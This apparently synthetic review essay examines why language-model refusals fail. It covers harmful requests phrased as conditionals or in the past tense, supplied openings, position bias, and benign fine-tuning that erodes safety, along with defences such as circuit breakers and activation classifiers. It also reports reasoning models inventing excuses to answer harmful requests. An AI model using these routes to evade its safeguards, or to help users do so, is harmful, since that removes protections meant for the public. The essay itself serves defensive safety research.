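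In a real model, the chain rule splits R exactly into contributions from components including the attention heads, the MLPs, the steps that rescale activations, and the connections that carry each layer's input forward. There is also a "terminal source", the part of the final refusal signal that perceived harm can't account for.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from a second assumption, that the functions involved are real-analytic. The values of such a function in any small part of a connected region determine it throughout that region. Some contributions to R vanish only under special conditions, so the attention heads and MLPs would have to cancel them near harmful requests and also produce good answers to harmless ones. If these two jobs require different functions, no single set of weights can do both exactly.

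The theorem rules out perfection, but it gives little indication of how much usefulness a developer would have to give up for a much safer model. Chen and colleagues don't prove that the two jobs require different functions in any actual model, and they acknowledge that making R small may be enough. A real-analytic function can also come very close to following one rule in one region and a different rule in another. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−50x)) is below 0.01 when x is less than −0.1 and above 0.99 when x is more than 0.1.

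They also measured R in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 successful cases of each of five jailbreak methods. Most of the shift from refusing to answering ran along R, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. This result depends on how they chose U, though. They used the direction that affected refusal in the original request, so R was zero there by definition. Jailbreaks often add words, and U excludes the positions of added words by definition. Any effect of those words on refusal therefore counts as escape, even if they also lower the model's estimate of how harmful the request is.

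The paper connects the terminal source with competing objectives, but R could be nonzero for other reasons, such as a bonus for commands. None of the five methods changes only the grammar of a request. The theory describes what several explanations have in common but doesn't help much in choosing between them.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations by what they predict and what evidence would count against them.

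| Explanation | Prediction | Failures it covers | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal bias towards familiar phrasing | Refusals fall for forms that are rare in the safety data and recover when developers add those forms | Harmful questions, conditionals and noun phrases; refusals of harmless commands | The gap between forms stays the same after developers balance the safety data |
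| Shallow alignment | Safety fails once an answer has begun without a refusal, whatever the form of the request | Supplied openings, optimised suffixes, unusual sampling settings, possibly further fine-tuning | Extending safety training to later tokens doesn't help against supplied openings |
| Refusal position bias | Models fail when the harm becomes clear only partway through an answer | Code completion, text completion, some unfinished sentences | Models trained only on early refusals often stop midway |
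| Competing objectives | Refusals fall when refusing would break an instruction or an established pattern | Required openings, bans on the wording of refusals, some role-play | Similar instructions that don't conflict with refusing work just as well |

These explanations can all be true of the same model because they concern different steps. A request's form affects whether the model starts to answer, and the depth of the model's safety training affects whether it stops once it has started. Useful experiments fix one problem and check whether another remains.

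### Does deeper alignment close the grammatical gap?

If models answered harmful conditionals only because their safety training barely extends past the first few tokens of a response, extending it further should nearly close the gap between forms. Klerings and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma-2 9B trained with recovery examples, the method Qi and colleagues developed. The gap in ASR@10 between commands and the worst form fell only from 25 to 19 percentage points.

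Better recovery should narrow the gap even if it doesn't change how the model reads grammar. Suppose a model starts to answer 2% of harmful commands and 30% of harmful conditionals, and recovery training then stops 80% of the harmful answers. The success rates fall to 0.4% and 6%, and the gap shrinks from 28 points to less than six. Allowing ten attempts would weaken this effect, but the real gap shrank by only about a quarter. Recovery probably stopped few of the answers that Gemma gave to requests in unfamiliar forms.

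Given this result, shallow alignment is unlikely to explain the whole grammatical gap in this model. It may explain none of it, because a difference of six points on 100 requests could be chance. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the two problems need separate solutions.

But the effect of recovery training could also depend on phrasing. If the training examples were mostly commands, the model may have learned to recover mainly after commands. Training on recovery examples in several grammatical forms would test this, and the test should cover more than one model.

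By contrast, deeper training does help with the failures that shallow alignment is meant to explain. Between positions 20 and 100, Kumar and colleagues' staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as standard DPO did. Models trained this way also resisted supplied openings better.

### Circuit breakers and grammatical form

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed a defence that doesn't depend on how a user gets the model to start a harmful answer. They fine-tune a copy of a model and keep the original frozen for comparison. If a is the original's activation on a piece of harmful text and a′ is the copy's, the loss is

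max(0, cos(a, a′))

The loss reaches zero when the two activations are perpendicular. The copy then can no longer process the text as the original did, and typically produces nonsense. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between a and a′, so training keeps the copy's behaviour much the same.

In ten tests in 2024, the method cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. With a supplied opening, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general ability hardly changed.

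Klerings and colleagues then tried all eight grammatical forms on two models with circuit breakers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Harmful commands reliably triggered the breakers, but harmful requests in other forms mostly got ordinary refusals. An ordinary refusal is still safe, so this finding is more about how the models refuse than how often they fail.

The defence assumes that a harmful request leads to similar activations however the user phrases it. If that were entirely true, the form of the request shouldn't affect whether the breakers respond. The result therefore counts against the idea that grammar matters only at the last step, when the model decides whether to refuse. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the model processes different forms along different internal pathways. An expert who used the analysis tool in *NeuroBreak* (2025) reached a similar view, finding that several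 families of jailbreaks shared one pathway while rewritten instructions took another, but this is one person's reading of a visual comparison.

How Zou and colleagues trained the breakers suggests another explanation. For models that already refuse well, they removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the ordinary examples so that the model would keep refusing as before. They therefore intended the model to refuse in the ordinary way, and what needs explaining is why commands trigger the breakers.

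The ordinary examples for both models included XSTest, whose alarming but harmless prompts are mostly questions. This may have trained the breakers to stay off when a dangerous-sounding request is phrased as a question. If so, the difference would be another bias from lopsided data rather than evidence of separate pathways. Retraining the breakers with equal numbers of questions and commands among the ordinary examples would help settle this.

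### Position bias as a separate failure

More of the usual safety training fixes some failures but barely affects others. Yuan and colleagues compared a Llama-3 70B model they trained on 3,000 ordinary refusals with Meta's official chat version, which had much more extensive training. They also trained Meta's version with their own method, which teaches the model to refuse at any point in an answer. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on 200 harmful questions.

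| Safety training | Cipher prompts | Handwritten jailbreaks | Code completion | Text completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ordinary refusals | 51.5 | 41.0 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| Meta's training | 0.0 | 3.0 | 80.5 | 90.0 |
| Meta's training, then refusals at any position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Meta's training nearly eliminated the failures in the first two columns but reduced those in the other two by only about five points. Teaching the model to refuse at any position then fixed most of the remaining failures. This supports treating position bias as a separate problem, since Meta's much broader safety training had left it in place. Meta's training differed from the researchers' in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of Meta's training stopped the cipher prompts.

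Position bias is closer to shallow alignment than to refusal bias, because in both explanations the problem comes from a lack of training examples where the refusal comes late. The two still differ somewhat, since training on recovery examples that switch to a refusal only once didn't fix the code completion failure.

### How much depends on the training run

Explanations based on training data can't fully predict which jailbreaks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared 150 small models made from 25 pretraining datasets. The researchers pretrained three models on each dataset, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, differing only in the order of the safety training examples. They measured how often each version failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

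These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Changing the data therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than starting a new run did. The dataset had more effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation, though this estimate has wide uncertainty.

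After a new pretraining run, the best of 91 jailbreak templates for a model was still the best in only 27% of comparisons. The grammatical results look much more consistent. Conditionals were the worst form in all 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested, so this weakness is unlikely to be specific to one run. The deeper-alignment result comes from a single model, so it doesn't have the same support.

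The study varied the pretraining data and, in one check, the source of the safety data. It didn't vary the grammar of the safety examples, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that their phrasing matters.

### Would better recognition of harm be enough?

Better recognition would help with requests near the threshold for refusal. In the toy model, a harmful request phrased as a conditional gets an answer if it has nine points for harm, and one more point would produce a refusal. The bonus for commands would remain, but it would matter for fewer harmful requests.

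A model may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. The o1 models often wrote that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered it anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that harm becomes easier to detect from the activations at inserted template markers as an answer continues, yet models often finish harmful answers.

Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier, separate from the model, to detect harmful text from the model's activations at each token of an answer. They replaced the answer with a refusal if the classifier flagged any token. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five tests.

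| Model | No added defence | Classifier | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

The classifier was nearly as effective as circuit breakers, with about the same number of refusals in ordinary conversations. The models' activations evidently contained enough information to stop most of the harmful answers, but the models' refusal training didn't make full use of it. The attackers in these tests weren't trying to fool the classifier, and the tests didn't vary the grammar of the requests.

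Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode an encoded request can't flag it. This may be necessary but isn't sufficient, since OpenAI's input filter for the o1 models let most past-tense requests through even though it could probably process the past tense. Safety mechanisms also need to be trained so that their decisions don't depend on familiar phrasing.

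Better judgement may even create a weakness. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that among 30 open models, those better at judging harm were more vulnerable to one class of request, with a correlation of 0.80.

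## How well fine-tuned safety survives further training

A model's refusals can be durable against new phrasings of a request and, separately, against further training. Tests of grammar, tense and supplied openings vary only the model's input. Further training changes the model's weights, and it is routine. Companies fine-tune chat models on their own data, anyone can fine-tune an open model, and developers train their own models in several stages.

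### Harmful examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tracked how Llama-2 7B Chat became less safe as they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A gradient step is one update of the weights, computed here from 64 examples.

A token-by-token comparison with the original model showed that fine-tuning had changed the first few tokens of the model's answers far more than the rest. This fits the idea of shallow alignment.

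### Limiting changes to the opening

If the first few words carry most of a model's safety, preventing them from changing much should protect it. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective to do this. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the target answer. Their version multiplies the push at position t by a weight

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

where r_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. At the start of training r_t is 1, so the weight is 1 and nothing differs from ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it used to be, its weight falls, and it falls faster when β_t is large.

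In the experiments, β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as likely as before, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. So training can still change most of the answer, but it soon stops changing the opening.

The table shows results for Llama-2 7B Chat, averaged over three runs. Task scores measure how well the model performs the task it was fine-tuned on, on a scale from 0 to 100.

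| Fine-tuning data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained | Task score before | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – | – |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The summaries contain nothing harmful, yet ordinary training on them raised the attack success rate to 23.4%. The constraint prevented nearly all of this increase and lowered summary quality by less than two points. It reduced performance more in maths, where the model lost about a quarter of the improvement that ordinary training gave it. This is a poor trade-off, because ordinary maths training had barely affected safety.

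In Gemma 7B, by contrast, ordinary training on the summaries raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, and the constraint did not lower performance on any of the three tasks beyond small fluctuations.

This method helps only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. It suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers without handing over the weights, but anyone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Protecting only the first tokens may also be too narrow. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that got past defences of this kind.

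Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, which teach a model to refuse after a harmful start to its response, also reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training, though often to a lesser degree.

### How harmless data weaken refusals

In later experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety much more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, both in per cent.

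| Training | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

The 75.4% is alarming, but the model also lost 14 points on the exam after only 100 examples. The training was evidently harsh, and some of the lost safety may be part of that wider damage. The last row is harder to explain this way, because with LoRA and 5,000 examples, the model kept most of its exam score and still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

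More safety training before fine-tuning did not reliably protect a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, which left both with an attack success rate of 0%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same 100 harmless examples then raised the rates to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. A 0% rate before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how long the refusals will last.

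The type of harmless data matters too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they counted as weakened refusal.

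Seven of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, each run using 1,600 examples from one of five datasets. General or coding instructions weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs. School maths and medical exam questions weakened it in only three of 42, all of which trained OLMo-2 13B on maths. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the rate by up to 26 points.

Fine-tuning on maths data may weaken a model's safety, but the findings conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the maths dataset GSM8K, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after maths or medical training. Differences in settings or scoring could explain the discrepancy, so anyone fine-tuning a model needs to test its safety afterwards, even if the data seems harmless.

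Fine-tuning on harmless instructions may weaken a model's safety partly because the model initially refuses some of them. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that when a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, it can also become more willing to answer harmful ones. This makes over-refusal harder to fix, because training a model to answer alarming but harmless requests may weaken the refusals that developers want to keep.

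### What remains after fine-tuning

A model that stops refusing may have lost its ability to recognise harm, or it may recognise harm as before but act on it less. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of each original chat model, then applied them without retraining to the fine-tuned versions. These classifiers work only if the original signal is still there, whereas retrained ones could have found the information in a new place.

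At the last token of the request, the frozen classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last template marker, just before the answer, the separation was typically 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had stayed where they were.

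This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal have separate signals. Some change at the marker is inevitable because the activation there produces the first word of the answer. Cao and colleagues checked for this with a classifier for request length. It also got worse at the marker, but its decline followed the loss of refusal much less closely.

The near-perfect result at the end of the request is less impressive than it looks, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and so also differed in topic and style. A classifier that mainly recognised alarming subjects would do well on them both before and after fine-tuning. Klerings and colleagues' probe, which had to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, was right only about 70% of the time.

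How quickly a model's safety can be restored is further evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase what it knows about harm. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what harm is, but they could teach it to refuse any alarming request, and the exam scores that Guo and colleagues checked afterwards can't rule that out.

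Two of their other arguments are weaker. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000 extra safety examples. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of harm had survived, but similar phrases also work well on pretrained models with no safety training. They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the only step after the final layer is converting its output into token probabilities.

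### Would some phrasings fail first?

If fine-tuning leaves the harm signal mostly intact but weakens its effect on refusal, then retraining and rephrasing may exploit the same weakness. In the earlier toy model, further training would first remove refusals for the phrasings that were already least likely to trigger them. A request needs ten points for a refusal, and phrasing it as a command adds four. If harmless fine-tuning raised the threshold to 13, the model would still refuse the severely harmful request as a command, with 16 points, but would now answer it as a conditional, with 12.

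The gap between forms could also shrink. Instruction data consist largely of commands with helpful answers, so training on them could remove the four-point bonus without changing the threshold. Harmful commands would then lose the most protection. Xiao and colleagues' experiment suggests this possibility, since training on harmless requests for lists or poems weakened refusals most for harmful requests in the same style.

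Testing a model on all eight grammatical forms before and after harmless fine-tuning would show which effect is larger and whether a developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with commands will overestimate its safety.

### Similarity between old and new data

The similarity between a model's original safety data and its later fine-tuning data may also help predict how much safety the model will lose. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argue that refusals weaken faster when the two datasets are more alike. In their view, such safety data teach the model to refuse over a narrow range of inputs, and the new training then overwrites this behavior.

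Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from pretrained Llama-2 so that they could control the safety data. They ranked safety examples by how similar their activations were to those for a later task, and trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar examples and a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on the task. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI after this fine-tuning for the models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

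| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, general instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, chat summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2 13B, general instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2 13B, chat summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The least similar safety data did best in every row, but mostly by a few points. Judging by the scores, the test probably used about 300 requests. The pattern also has exceptions. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on harmful examples, the version with the least similar safety data gave slightly more harmful answers than the version with the most similar data.

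The amount of safety data had a larger effect. With all 7,774 examples, the 7B model gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after further training on general instructions and 29.7% after further training on chat summaries. When safety examples made up 3% of the later training data, the rate fell to 21.7% for general instructions and 2.7% for chat summaries.

These results seem to conflict with the advice to write safety examples in the same form as the requests a model will face. Timing probably explains the difference. Xiao and colleagues mixed matching safety examples into the harmless fine-tuning data, so the model learned from both at once. Hsiung and colleagues used theirs in an earlier stage, so later data of a similar kind could overwrite their effect. Matching examples may therefore be most useful in the last stage of training, and developers may need to add them again whenever they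 fine-tune the model.

Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety data secret, because an attacker who has the data could choose similar examples for fine-tuning. Judging by the table, the gain would be modest. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking how safety examples are phrased, as Klerings and colleagues did for three open model families.

### Reasoning past a refusal

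Training a model to reason about maths or code can also weaken its refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Attack success rates were below 5% before the reasoning training and 60% to 95% after it. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these rates may include some mild cases.

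In their written reasoning, the models often justified answering by supposing that the user might be a security professional or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the request suggested either. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model.

The reasoning models self-jailbroke even though they could still recognize harmful requests. When asked directly, they correctly classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they noted in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

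To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of one of the models, s1.1 7B, one for willingness to comply and another for perceived harm. In 102 cases, they compared an excuse with a replacement sentence that the model generated from the same point. The excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the replacement hardly changed either. Strengthening the harm signal just after an excuse brought refusals back.

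An excuse of this kind has much the same effect as a user's rephrasing, except that the model supplies it. The o1 models did something similar with past-tense requests. After harmless training, a model can turn a plainly worded harmful request into a milder one before answering it, which is perhaps the clearest connection between the two kinds of durability.

It also shows a limit of measuring the harm signal at the end of the request, as Cao and colleagues did. The signal may weaken during a long chain of reasoning, and a measurement taken before the model starts to write would miss that. Cao and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models they used, so their results don't cover this.

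### Teaching the reasons for a refusal

Reasoning can also protect refusals if the training data include reasoning about safety. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 7B from the same starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about requests under published usage policies to the original 1,000 reasoning examples. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and did as well as before in maths and science. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

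This is good evidence that a small amount of policy reasoning can prevent the loss. It doesn't show that the resulting refusals last longer than ordinary ones, because the safety examples were part of the same training run as the maths and science examples. Testing that would mean training the repaired model again on reasoning data alone.

Some developers want models to learn reasons more generally. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models replaced an earlier list of standalone principles and mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. In theory, a model that refuses because of the likely harm should depend less on the wording of a request. Kim and Kim's experiment with small open models gives this idea some support, because training on reasons instead of stock phrases reduced over-refusal. But the experiment didn't test new grammatical forms or further fine-tuning,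 and a document about values can't show how either will affect a model's behavior.

### Spreading refusal through the network

Another approach is to make refusal depend on more of the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) build on the observation that a small share of a model's neurons produces much of its refusal behavior. They trained models on preference pairs while gradually switching those neurons off, so that other parts of the network had to learn to refuse. At the end, they switched the neurons back on.

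The researchers then tried ten ways of rewriting harmful requests, including role-play and several kinds of persuasion. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 41.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 48.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 53.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8 | 27.2 |

None of the training examples used these rewritings, so the models became more robust to phrasings they had not been trained on. The method also made it much harder to disable refusal by tampering with neurons or removing the refusal direction. In Gemma, the gains against tampering came largely from switching off neurons during training, since the same preference training without that step gave much less protection.

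The advantage over older methods is less clear for rewritten requests alone. Circuit breakers brought Llama-3 8B down to 16.1%, slightly below the new method's result. Over-refusal barely changed in any of the four models, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured it on 100 XSTest prompts after training on the other 150.

They exclude malicious fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. Refusal that depends on more neurons might take longer to remove through further training, but that isn't safe to assume, because Guo and colleagues' extra safety training also gave excellent results until someone trained the model again.

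### Refusals and filters in leading models

The companies with the most capable models no longer rely on refusal training alone. OpenAI describes separate layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026: the model refuses some requests, classifiers monitor for misuse (some use the model's activations), and later checks search for abuse that got through.

OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training methods and says in its safety overview that the improvement extends to longer interactions.

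The share of requests that got past refusal therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. A user who made ten attempts could still succeed at least once up to 59% of the time, although the filters would stop some of those attempts.

Filters add less protection when they fail on the same inputs as the model. If a filter catches 90% of whatever gets past the model, regardless of wording, the overall failure rate falls from 8.5% to 0.85%. But OpenAI's filter for the o1 models in 2024 was weak against past-tense requests, as were the models themselves. A filter trained on familiar phrasings could miss the same unfamiliar ones as the model, and so add little protection against the requests the model fails to refuse.

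Anthropic's jailbreak findings for its 2026 models also describe whole systems, so they don't show how often the model alone would have refused. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has classifiers on top. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and says it chose a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

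Anthropic's tests of ordinary harmful requests are more informative about the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful messages, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its own website, which protects only the products that use that prompt.

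Keeping the weights private also protects these models from the kind of retraining that damaged Llama and Qwen, because outsiders can't fine-tune them freely. A separate filter also helps, because it stays the same when the model changes. These measures are practical, but they don't make the refusals themselves more durable.

### Removing dangerous material

Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on filters, since anyone running the model can leave them out. They can instead try to limit what the model can do. If a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, rephrasing the request can't elicit it, and fine-tuning has to teach that knowledge rather than just stop the model from refusing.

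In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so removing the data erased about a sixth of the new model's gain.

General improvements in coding and reasoning, which are hard to separate from hacking ability, may account for much of the rest. The base model is another likely reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the differences in post-training. Removing data during post-training would leave whatever the base model had already learned.

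The 81% score also measures the model's ability rather than how often it refuses. To test whether the removal lasts, researchers could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on a small amount of hacking material and see how quickly its score returns to 90.5%. A quick recovery would mean that Moonshot had mostly suppressed the skill, much as refusal training does.
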